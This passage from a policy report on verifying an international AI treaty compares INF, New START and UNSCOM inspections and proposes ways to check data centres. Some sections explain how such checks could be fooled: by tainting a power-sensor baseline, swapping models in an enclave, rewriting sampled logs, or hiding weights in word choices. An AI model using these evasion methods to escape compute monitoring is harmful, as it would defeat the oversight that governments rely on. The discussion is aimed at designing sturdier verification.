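That treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban was hard to check at one Soviet factory, in Votkinsk in the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

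*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the negotiators' solution. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one factory in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. American inspectors arrived at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. They could not enter the plant, but they could patrol the fence, measure and X-ray any wagon large enough to hold a banned missile, and have a canister opened eight times a year.

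The United States made no lookalike missile, so the Soviet Union had less reason to watch an American factory. For reciprocity, it still got an inspection post at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Soviet inspectors patrolled a two-mile fence and checked the larger loads with a tape measure and a measuring rod. Hercules was a private business, as most AI developers are, and it had foreign officers at its gate for years. The American general in charge promised that escorts would make sure the Soviet inspectors "do what they have to, but no more", according to FAS.

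Each government had inspectors living under the other's control, so a government that harassed the other side's inspectors could expect the same for its own. This gave both posts some protection, though neither had a police force to protect its rights. According to FAS, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see it for themselves.

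The Americans needed 20 months to bring their X-ray scanner into use, and it then caused a serious dispute. Soviet officials objected to how the Americans stored the images and to the safety procedures. On 1 March 1990 they refused to let a missile wagon go through the scanner. The wagon stood in a building under American watch until 9 March, when the Soviets opened the canister for the inspectors and then took the wagon away unscanned. Two more wagons left unscanned that day.

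Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then, and that the administration feared critics would use the episode against new arms treaties. According to FAS, experts from both governments spent five days together at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The dispute could have ended the inspections, but the two governments settled it in about four weeks without a mediator because both wanted the next treaty.

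Besides their work at the posts, American inspectors had made 452 visits to check missile stocks, the destruction of missiles and the closure of bases, according to one official tally reproduced by FAS. The United States had also escorted 270 foreign teams. All INF inspections ended in May 2001, as planned in the treaty.

### New START

Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in February 2011, inspectors made short visits to bases. The earlier START treaty had counted each launcher as carrying a fixed number of warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, New START limited the warheads actually deployed, so inspectors had to check the numbers on individual missiles.

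Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites such as storage and repair facilities. The inspecting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed, and the team named the base only after arriving. In the first year, each country used all 18 of its inspections, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In all, the two countries carried out 328 inspections, about nine years' worth at the full quota.

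The pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused. It argued that Western sanctions, visa rules and flight restrictions kept its inspectors from traveling, so resuming would give the Americans an advantage. Washington said Russian inspectors could still travel. No neutral body could decide whether the inspections would still be reciprocal.

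Russia declared the treaty suspended from 28 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The U.S. State Department (2025) called the suspension legally invalid and reported that Russia had also stopped sending data and attending the treaty's joint commission. The United States retaliated by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

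The inspections stopped because of a virus and then a war, not because of any problem at the missile bases. Accusations about compliance grew just as the states lost their means of checking them.

### Why the joint commissions could not settle a dispute

Each of these treaties had a joint commission in which the two governments discussed problems. The commission could decide only what both governments accepted, and it had no investigators of its own. Each government analysed the evidence itself and reached its own conclusion about the other's compliance (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

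The commissions handled technical questions well. According to FAS, the INF commission in Geneva took up problems at Votkinsk and Magna and worked out a memorandum on equipment and procedures in December 1989. The commission also shortened the length at which a load leaving the plant in Magna, Utah, counted as suspicious, from 3.68 metres to 3.25.

Accusations of cheating were harder to resolve. In 1983 the United States complained about a radar the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union claimed this one was for tracking satellites. In 1987 it let three members of the US Congress visit, and they doubted the claim. In the treaty's commission, Soviet representatives had to concede that the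 radar would track satellites poorly.

President Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, six years after the complaint. The commission had helped establish the facts, but it could not make him act on them. Podvig and Woolf attribute his decision largely to his wish for more arms control. American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would probably not approve a new treaty while the dispute continued.

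A commission could also agree to overlook an apparent violation. START banned Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile or passing off the result as a new type. In 2007 Russia more or less did this when it tested a single-warhead missile with several warheads under a new name. The United States chose not to object, and the commission agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would distinguish the "new" type from the old one. This kept the treaty going, but a neutral inspector might well have reported a violation.

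The commission failed when neither side was ready to compromise. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty, but the commission did not formally meet on the case until late 2016. The United States did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and it described the alleged violation a year later. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was probably convincing, but the United States showed it only to some NATO allies. Russia could therefore say it did not know what it had to answer.

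In December 2018, Russia refused to let the United States inspect the missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). Russia had no duty to allow an inspection, since the treaty's inspection rights had expired 17 years earlier. The following month it displayed a launcher and canister to foreign officers, but the Americans did not attend. Inspecting a stationary missile would not have settled much, because the dispute was over how far it had flown in earlier tests from a different launcher. The United States withdrew and the treaty ended in August 2019.

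The same problem would arise if Washington used intercepted messages to accuse Beijing of a secret training run. Washington could not easily give Beijing something specific to answer while protecting its sources. A joint commission would be more useful when both sides already have the facts. It could decide, for example, whether three approved training runs amounted to one forbidden run, without waiting for a treaty amendment.

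### A visit to a North Korean tunnel

Rival states can also agree on a single inspection that no treaty provides for. In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. If this was true, North Korea was breaking the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The Clinton administration considered an inspection essential to preserving the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*.

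The United States asked to see the whole site and to make return visits. North Korea demanded $300 million. In March 1999 it agreed to the visits, and the United States offered help with a potato-growing project, along with about 100,000 tons of food. The United States denied that it had paid for access, but the timing suggests that the food helped secure it.

Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean site from 20 to 22 May 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large tunnel complex that was almost entirely bare rock. FAS reports that the State Department concluded the complex held no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its shape did not suit a reactor. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on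 Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

About nine months passed between the newspaper reports and the visit, so reporters asked whether the North Koreans had cleared the site. The State Department's spokesman replied that nobody could have pulled the wool over American eyes "when there wasn't any wool", according to the Acronym Institute. He had a point, because people can remove machines from a tunnel, but they cannot easily make finished rock look unfinished again. Inspecting a data centre would not offer the same reassurance, because its owner could delete the logs without changing how the building looks.

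The finding that the site was harmless was also believable because it came from the United States, which had raised the suspicion and had every reason to look hard. The same finding from a friend of North Korea would have carried less weight. A rival's accusation is much easier to dismiss, so reciprocal inspection may be better at clearing an innocent state than at convincing the world that a guilty one broke the agreement.

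The visit showed only what was inside one mountain. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment elsewhere, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. An accuser that bargains for months over the wrong site can learn what is there and still miss the violation. Paying for access also gives a poor government a reason to make another tunnel look suspicious.

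### What 60 years of treaties show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, in the same work as their proposal for automatic inspections. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms used the parties' own inspectors and 4.9% used inspectors from an institution, compared with 47.4% that used an institution's inspectors in multilateral treaties.

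They attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of coordination. Two countries need one set of arrangements to inspect each other. Ten countries would need 45, and the 193 members of the UN would need 18,528. A shared inspectorate replaces all of these with one team, and its findings are harder to dismiss as the work of an enemy.

The count is good evidence of what governments have been willing to sign. If the United States and China negotiated alone, past practice suggests they would use their own inspectors. But the number of independent cases is much smaller than 99, because one pair of governments wrote most of the famous bilateral treaties and copied provisions from one to the next. The tenfold difference also depends on very few exceptions, perhaps 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms, compared with 18 of 38 multilateral ones. These counts are inferred from the published percentages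 and the total of 99.

A count of provisions also does not show whether they worked. New START's inspections ran for nine years and then stopped permanently, and no state seems to have used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. The data also exclude treaties that governments never signed because they could not agree on who should inspect.

The exceptions may be more useful to a negotiator than the averages. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint agency to monitor their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites but report to the agency, and the IAEA inspects as well. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, any of the main member states can send its own observers to any other country's station at any time. The United States and China could borrow from either model.

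Rival states have also agreed to let each other watch from a distance. Starting with their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools such as satellites and signal interception, when these were used to check compliance. They also promised not to deliberately hide things from these tools. The agreements thus made some spying an accepted way to verify compliance.

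An AI treaty with many members would have precedent for including a non-interference clause. Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is multilateral, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe has such clauses too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten non-interference clauses in their data, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties, but their database may leave out these multilateral examples or classify them differently.

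In an AI agreement, a ban on concealment could make disguising a data centre a violation in itself. An investigator could then report a breach without proving that anyone had trained a model there.

### The American and Chinese efforts in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement proposed by MIRI combines an international agency with a version of mutual inspection. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, drawing on its own intelligence services and the agency's files. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on reaching their own conclusions, and think two separate efforts are less likely to miss a violation than one.

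An American and a Chinese inspector would also have to be present at a site before it could start a training run above 10²² FLOP, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The two countries would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, and they could place auditors inside organisations that seemed especially risky.

Letting inspectors approve each other's training runs would give the two governments much more power over each other than the INF Treaty did. Soviet inspectors in Utah could only watch the gate and check what left the plant, but a Chinese inspector in California could stop a company from training a model. The draft lets either inspector withhold approval without giving a reason. If China delayed an American run, the United States could delay a Chinese one the next day, and both could say they were only being careful.

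The separate efforts would still not give either country a right to enter an undeclared site. If the United States suspected a hidden Chinese data centre and China blocked a challenge inspection in the Executive Council, American analysts might build a strong case from satellite images, chip records, interviews and the agency's files, but they could not inspect the site.

Other countries would get much less. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Brazil would have no inspectors of its own at American or Chinese data centres and no automatic right to the agency's files about them.

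### Could it work between the United States and China?

The United States and China have never had a nuclear arms treaty with each other, so they would start without the habits that Washington and Moscow built up over decades. But China has some experience with reciprocal inspection. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit troops near their shared borders and allow inspections there.

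American officials have also inspected Chinese companies. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranged for the US Commerce Department to visit Chinese buyers of sensitive American goods and check whether they were using them as promised. When visits stalled, the United States announced in October 2022 that it would restrict exports to companies it could not check within 60 days. The ministry then became more cooperative. The inspections were not reciprocal, and the threat of restrictions works only while Chinese companies want American goods, but the arrangement is a rare case of one rival inspecting the other's technology firms.

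Rival states could start inspections quickly because neither would have to recruit an international team or win an outside vote. Short-notice visits would still be too slow to catch a training run. With New START's 32 hours of warning, a 28-hour run on 10,000 H100s that began when notice was given would end four hours before inspectors landed, and they would still have to travel to the site.

A permanent post would work much better. Each country could name one large data centre and let the other keep a small team outside it. The team would count servers entering and leaving, and guard a meter on the power supply. A power meter can reveal a training run only if it is installed before the run starts, and the team could ensure this without entering the building. This is an inference from the monitoring posts under the INF Treaty, and neither government has proposed such an arrangement.

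Such a post would cover only the named site. Missiles had to leave Votkinsk by rail, but someone could send a finished model over a network or carry it out on a portable drive, so watching the gate would reveal little about where the model went. Still, if a dispute arose about that data centre, both governments would already have months of readings to use as evidence.

A national team can draw on experts who would never work for an international agency. At Votkinsk, the United States used military officers alongside 23 specialists from a contractor, Hughes, who ran the equipment. Washington could similarly send engineers from its national laboratories to a Chinese data centre, and China could do the same in the United States. Both would know that the visitors understood what they were looking at.

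**Spying.** Each side would have to assume that the other's inspectors reported to its intelligence services. The first two American commanders at Votkinsk had been military attachés in Moscow, a job that consists largely of gathering military information openly. International teams can be used for spying too. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. But a rival's inspectors openly work for its government, so they don't need to appear neutral.

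Even with equal inspection rights, a country that leads in AI would have more to lose from a visit, and Trump has already said that a leader does not open up to others. The INF negotiators got around a similar mismatch by choosing sites that addressed one side's concern and gave the other a matching right. The United States could offer a data centre that runs finished models for customers and keep foreign inspectors away from its most advanced training sites, but China would then probably offer something that revealed just as little.

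Either government could suspend the inspections by itself, for reasons unrelated to AI. A crisis over Taiwan or a new round of chip sanctions could close both posts within a day. This would be most likely when relations were bad, which is also when an accusation would be most dangerous. Each side could limit the damage by keeping a full copy of the readings as they came in, so that it would still have the earlier evidence if the posts closed.

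Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. Allowing foreign officials into a data centre would go well beyond a dialogue and an incident channel.

A government outside the arrangement would have to rely on the rivals' own inspectors. If American officials reported a Chinese violation and China denied it, India or Indonesia would have no neutral finding to consult. In the 9M729 case, NATO members that saw the American evidence supported the conclusion, but they were US allies. The two rivals might also quietly settle a violation that harmed someone else, much as the START commission settled for a red box.

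If an American or Chinese AI agent attacked a hospital in Kenya, the hospital could not use the inspections. Kenya's government could ask one of the two powers to inspect the other, but it would depend on that power's interest in the case. Washington and Beijing could let the affected country add an observer to the team, as the Antarctic Treaty in effect does by letting several states inspect the same station. Both would have to agree to this in advance, knowing that the observer might one day investigate them.

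## How can an investigation protect model weights, code and military secrets?

Whoever does the inspecting, an accused state has to reveal something about its computers to clear itself. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would prove a state's innocence may also make it less secure. Five kinds of secret are at stake in an AI case:

- Model weights, the product of the whole training run.
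- Training methods, such as the code, the choice of data and the tricks that make a run cheaper.
- Customer data, because a cloud company's logs may contain patients' records or a law firm's drafts.
- Military workloads, which could show what an army is planning and how far it relies on AI.
- The accuser's intelligence sources. A request to see hall 3 on the night of 14 March tells the accused that somebody was watching hall 3.

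A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, whereas most secrets in arms control are descriptions of something. A spy who memorised the layout of a missile factory would still have to build the factory, but a thief with suitable chips could run a copied model the same day. The owner might never notice the theft, because nothing would be missing. A 10-gigabit connection can carry a one-terabyte model out of a building in about 13 minutes. The copy loses value as better models appear, so a theft matters most in the first year or so.

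The weights are also easier to guard because they are so large. A 100-page report contains less than a megabyte of text, under a millionth of the size of that model, so investigators who leave with only a report can't be carrying the weights. But a training method may fit on a single page, so the report could easily contain one, and an engineer could memorize it.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through managed access, meaning negotiated limits on what inspectors may see. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires inspectors to use the least intrusive methods that will answer their question. They may not look for unrelated information, or keep it if they collect it by accident. The accused state can also take the protective measures below. The data-centre versions are inferences, since no AI agreement contains them.

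| What the accused state may do | In a data centre | What inspectors could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Clear desks and whiteboards | Notes on a forbidden experiment |
| Cover equipment and displays | Put sheets over cabling and custom chips | The chip count, unless serial numbers stay visible |
| Log off computers | Lock every terminal | Most evidence of what the chips did |
| Limit sample tests to whether banned chemicals are present | Let software report only whether a run broke the limit | The run's exact size and its purpose |
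| Make inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random | Make them choose servers, or hours of logs | Violations in the parts they did not choose |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Let one engineer read the code | A second opinion |

Random selection of servers works best. If 5% of the 1,250 servers in a 10,000-chip data centre contained unregistered chips, inspectors could open 60 servers at random, leave the other 1,190 closed, and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one with unregistered chips.

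Inspectors could sample logs in the same way. A 28-hour training run takes up about 4% of a 30-day month, and 75 randomly chosen hours would have roughly a 95% chance of including part of it. But the operator could rewrite the logs for those hours once it knew which they were, so it should have to hand over a hash of the whole month's logs before the draw.

If the accused state refuses full access, it has to make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspicion another way. At a chemical plant, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors looking into a data hall from the doorway would see racks of equipment but learn almost nothing about the computation. An AI agreement would have to list better substitutes, such as a power record or one of the automated checks described below.

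A state may not use these protections to hide a violation, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether it was doing so. States could avoid some of these disputes by keeping military computing in separate buildings. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

The convention's rules on observers would need the most caution. The accuser can name an observer, who may stay in contact with the accuser's embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the team. The accused state decides what the observer sees inside the site. In an AI case, the observer might be an engineer from the accused state's main competitor, so many governments would probably keep that person outside the site.

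### Studying the evidence on site

The simplest protection is to let investigators study records inside the data centre and take away only their written findings. They could start as soon as governments agreed to it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technical methods that are not ready, though more access also exposes more sensitive information.

The two sides would first have to agree on a computer for the analysis. The accused state would worry that the inspectors' computer was recording secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the state's computer was showing them false data. The inspectors could bring several identical computers. The state would pick some to take apart, and the inspectors would use one of the others and leave it behind.

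Their memories would still leak. The accused could also show them a convincing set of false logs, so they would need a measurement that does not depend on the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one with a sensor clamped around a chip's power cable:

1. The inspectors record the current while the chip does permitted work.
2. They fit a statistical model to these recordings, which serve as the reference.
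3. They leave the sensor running, and it raises an alarm when the current stops looking like permitted work.

With this method, inspectors never see the code or the weights, and they don't need examples of forbidden training. The method caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

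An operator could defeat the system by cheating while the inspectors make their reference recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The system then missed one type of disguised training completely and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip was doing while they recorded.

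These results come from one chip running small models. If the false alarm rate held for 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, but that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. The recordings may also be sensitive. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from the power use of chips, so an operator could reasonably object to a foreign government taking home readings made almost 200,000 times a second.

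### Tests that report only "compliant" or "not compliant"

Software could inspect the sensitive data and report to investigators only whether the accused state had complied with the rule. Harack and colleagues propose isolated human assessors who would also give only a yes-or-no answer, but these people would have seen the data.

The automated version would use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, which lets outsiders check that nobody has swapped the program. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test one of Google's commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

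1. Google and the testers checked the enclave's signed hash.
2. Google sent in the encrypted weights, and the testers sent in encrypted questions that no model had seen before.
3. Both sides approved the code, and the model answered the questions inside the enclave.
4. The enclave released the agreed output.

The testers came from AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, and their questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The design hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so they learned much more than a yes or no, but the same design could release only a yes or no. The trial was a real advance on a similar one in 2024, which had used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

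Hiding the questions from the accused state would be especially useful to an accuser. If the accuser's spies had learned that a secret military model responded to a certain command, investigators could test for that response without revealing to the accused what the spies knew.

Even an investigation limited to yes-or-no answers can leak secrets. One answer reveals very little, but 20 can pick out one possibility from a million. An investigator who kept asking questions might slowly work out how large a model was or what its owner had trained it on. The two sides would need to limit the number of questions, and someone would have to check that each one concerned the agreement.

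The accused state could cheat by putting a harmless model in the enclave and keeping the forbidden one elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the weights under test match those the developer trained or deployed. That check would work for a model in public use, but a state could leave a secret model undeclared.

The enclave also requires trust. Trask and colleagues explain that it is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire. In their trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave's signature. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, and accepted this. China would have far more reason to object, because the cloud company and the chip makers were all American. The United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese enclave.

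Companies already sell this kind of protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions it has approved. But Trask and colleagues used one H100 chip, and the largest models need many chips working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates enclaves on AI chips as needing more research before governments could rely on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists as a research priority having independent teams try to fool such systems. A company might accept the remaining risk for a safety test, but a government accused of breaking a treaty probably would not.

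Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a developer could produce a mathematical proof of a statement about a model, which an auditor or anyone else could check without seeing the model.

Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation are slow to generate. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for a model with a billion parameters. As a crude extrapolation, suppose a query takes 2 × 10¹² operations and its proof takes 100 seconds. At that rate, proving a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one machine more than a million years, or a million machines about a year and a half. Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster method that checks only samples of the computation,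 but it is for confirming a model's answers, not its training.

### Fingerprints that investigators can check later

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a traffic-hashing device that could also protect the operator's secrets, because inspectors would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter on the cable to the inspectors would give the operator a copy of everything they received, so the operator could check that no secrets were leaving with the hashes, and neither side would have to trust the other's equipment.

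In a dispute, the investigators would pick some of the hashes, and a secure facility would check the original data without showing it to them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The number of checks needed would be the same for a small data centre and a huge one.

Hashes reveal almost nothing by themselves, although someone who guessed the exact contents of a short record could confirm the guess by hashing it. Most of the risk would come later, when the original data reached the facility. The operator would also have to store all the data until the agreement allowed it to be deleted. A lost record would look the same as a destroyed one, so the agreement would have to penalize both.

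The operator could try to smuggle out the results of secret work by hiding them in the model's ordinary answers, because the choice between two equally good words can carry part of a message. The researchers estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits a second in this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days, even if inspectors re-ran the answers to check them. This worst case assumes that the whole cluster is busy answering customers and that the operator controls every answer. Software that gives exactly the same output each time it is given the same input would prevent most of this smuggling.

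Nobody has built the device yet, but the researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Their simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. They point out that existing equipment already processes traffic at that speed.

### Re-running the work on machines both sides trust

Re-running a sample of the work gives the strongest evidence about a declared training run, but it also puts the most at risk, because the computers used would hold nearly everything worth stealing.

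Those computers would need a jointly inspected building with no outside connection, like the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Only a statement of whether the results matched would leave the building, and the two governments would also have to agree on how to erase or destroy the storage drives afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters for this purpose, which would be easier to secure than a full data centre.

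Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", mainly because a chip can contain hidden circuits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Software updates cannot fix a chip with a hidden circuit. The two governments could instead monitor the wires around the chips, so that a compromised chip could not send anything out.

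A cheat could also hide within the margin that checks must allow for rounding differences, but this problem is shrinking. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large model produce identical results every time, reportedly with little loss of speed.

This method is the furthest from being ready to use, because no facility exists that both the United States and China would trust with their best models. Scher and Thiergart list such a facility among the projects governments would have to start early.

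### How spying damaged the inspections in Iraq

Inspectors with excellent access can lose their credibility if a government uses them as spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Its inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy any document and take samples out of the country.

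The UN inspectors in Iraq needed help from national intelligence services. The United States lent them a U-2 spy plane, and American analysts studied the photographs. The inspectors also took some of the pictures to Israel for analysis, and Iraq protested. In 1995 the inspectors used documents from Israel to confront an Iraqi biologist, Rihab Taha, about large purchases of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of it in 1988, although its hospitals used only about 200 kilograms a year. Taha then admitted that she had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin.

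Iraq complained for years that the commission was a cover for American espionage. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. In early 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence engineers had posed as UN technicians and installed equipment to spy on Iraqi sites without the knowledge of the commission's chairman, Richard Butler. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that the aim was to find Saddam Hussein and target him in the bombing. Butler denied that foreign agencies had used the commission in this way.

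The reports made Iraq's complaint look justified and the commission harder for other governments to defend, though they came after the inspectors had left and so did not cause the breakdown. The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999, with Russia, China and France abstaining, and Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002. Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its staff and paid their salaries, whereas the new commission's inspectors were UN employees, who were not supposed to take instructions from any government.

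An AI agency would be open to the same abuse. In Iraq, inspectors suspected that the security services guarding Saddam were also hiding weapons, so information about those services could help an inspector or a bomber. A map of a data centre's power supply could likewise help an inspector estimate its computing capacity or an attacker shut it down. An agency could not easily refuse all intelligence, because satellite images and tips may be its only way to find an undeclared site. It could accept information from governments but give them only its published findings. The MIRI draft would instead have the agency share its files with the United States and China.

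### Who learns the secrets under each option?

| Option | Who sees the accused state's secrets | Where they go next | Who sees the accuser's intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | Permanent inspectors and analysts | Many stay for years | The agency, and perhaps its council |
| UN mechanism | Experts and laboratories from the roster | Back to governments, universities or companies | The Secretary-General's staff and the team |
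| Panel for one dispute | A handful of specialists | Back to their old jobs | The panel, on terms the accuser negotiates |
| Rival inspection | The accuser's own officials | Back to the accuser's government | Only the accuser |

An agency can do the most to control its staff. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not pass what they learn to any state. According to FAS, they also sign individual secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Most model weights would probably lose their value within five years, but a training method could stay useful for longer. An agency's main weakness is that it would collect secrets from every member in one place, making it a tempting target for hackers.

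A UN mechanism would store little sensitive material between cases, but it would share that material more widely during each case. If three laboratories each needed a copy of a model to compare it with a victim's logs, thieves could steal it from any of the three. The experts would also return to their usual employers, some of which are government laboratories. A secrecy agreement with the UN might not stop an expert from telling her own government what she had seen if it asked.

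A panel would probably expose the fewest secrets, because a few people would study one question and then disband. The accused state could negotiate the terms before admitting anyone, as OpenAI did when it kept the right to remove non-public information from a report. But the panel would have no secure building or trained security staff of its own, so it would have to borrow them, perhaps from the accused state.

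A rival's officials are the worst people for the accused state to show its secrets to, but the accuser's secrets are safest when its own officials investigate. American inspectors could follow up a tip from an intercepted message without showing the message to anyone outside their government, whereas an agency or a panel would usually want to see some of the evidence first.

The automated checks would narrow these differences, because it would matter much less who received the results if the checks released only the word "compliant". Somebody would still have to guard the machines and approve the questions. Two rivals might guard the machines together well, since each would watch for cheating by the other, while a neutral panel decided what to ask.

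## Where would qualified and impartial AI investigators come from?

Automated checks would still need people to guard the machines, approve the questions and work out why two measurements disagree. Many of the people who know large AI models best work for American or Chinese companies, and the accused state may reject an investigator from one of those companies even if that person fully understands the evidence.

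### What a team has to know

To investigate a suspected training site, a team would need five skills:

- **Data-centre engineering**, to judge from the power supply, cooling and cabling how many chips a hall could run, and where to put a meter.
- **Chip identification.** The hardware inventory that Krawec describes covers memory, storage and networking equipment as well as chips. Someone has to notice when a label doesn't match the part underneath it.
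- **Training and evaluating large models**, to read a training log, re-run part of a job and recognise when an explanation makes no technical sense.
- **Digital forensics**, to copy logs without altering them and to find entries that somebody has deleted or forged.
- **Inspection practice**, which includes interviewing witnesses, negotiating with site managers and recording who has handled each piece of evidence.

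Hardly anyone will have all five. The OPCW already divides its work among specialists. Its job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)*, which closed in February 2026, was for analytical chemists, chemical production technologists, munitions specialists, and health and safety specialists. An AI agency could recruit in the same way. It would probably struggle most to find model specialists, whereas police forces and banks already employ forensic examiners, and many countries have data-centre engineers.

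Even a brilliant engineer straight from an AI company would have no training in inspection practice, and it is easy to underestimate how much is needed. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists a year of courses that included interviewing, handling samples in realistic scenarios and, for 18 inspectors, diplomatic negotiation. Applicants to be IAEA inspectors should expect six months of training, according to the agency's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*.

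### Pay and the seven-year limit

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The agencies' job advertisements support their estimate for ordinary inspectors. The OPCW offered $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year, and the IAEA offered about $107,000 in salary and cost-of-living adjustment for a *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*. Senior posts pay more than the estimated range, with about $150,000 for the OPCW's *Head of Inspection Team Personnel* and about $157,000 for a senior inspector at the IAEA.

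The IAEA's salaries are tax-free, which narrows the gap. But an engineer who earned $500,000 and paid half of it in tax would still take home more than twice an ordinary inspector's pay. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also have fewer well-paid alternatives, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025. An AI agency might get as many applications and still attract few people who had trained a large model.

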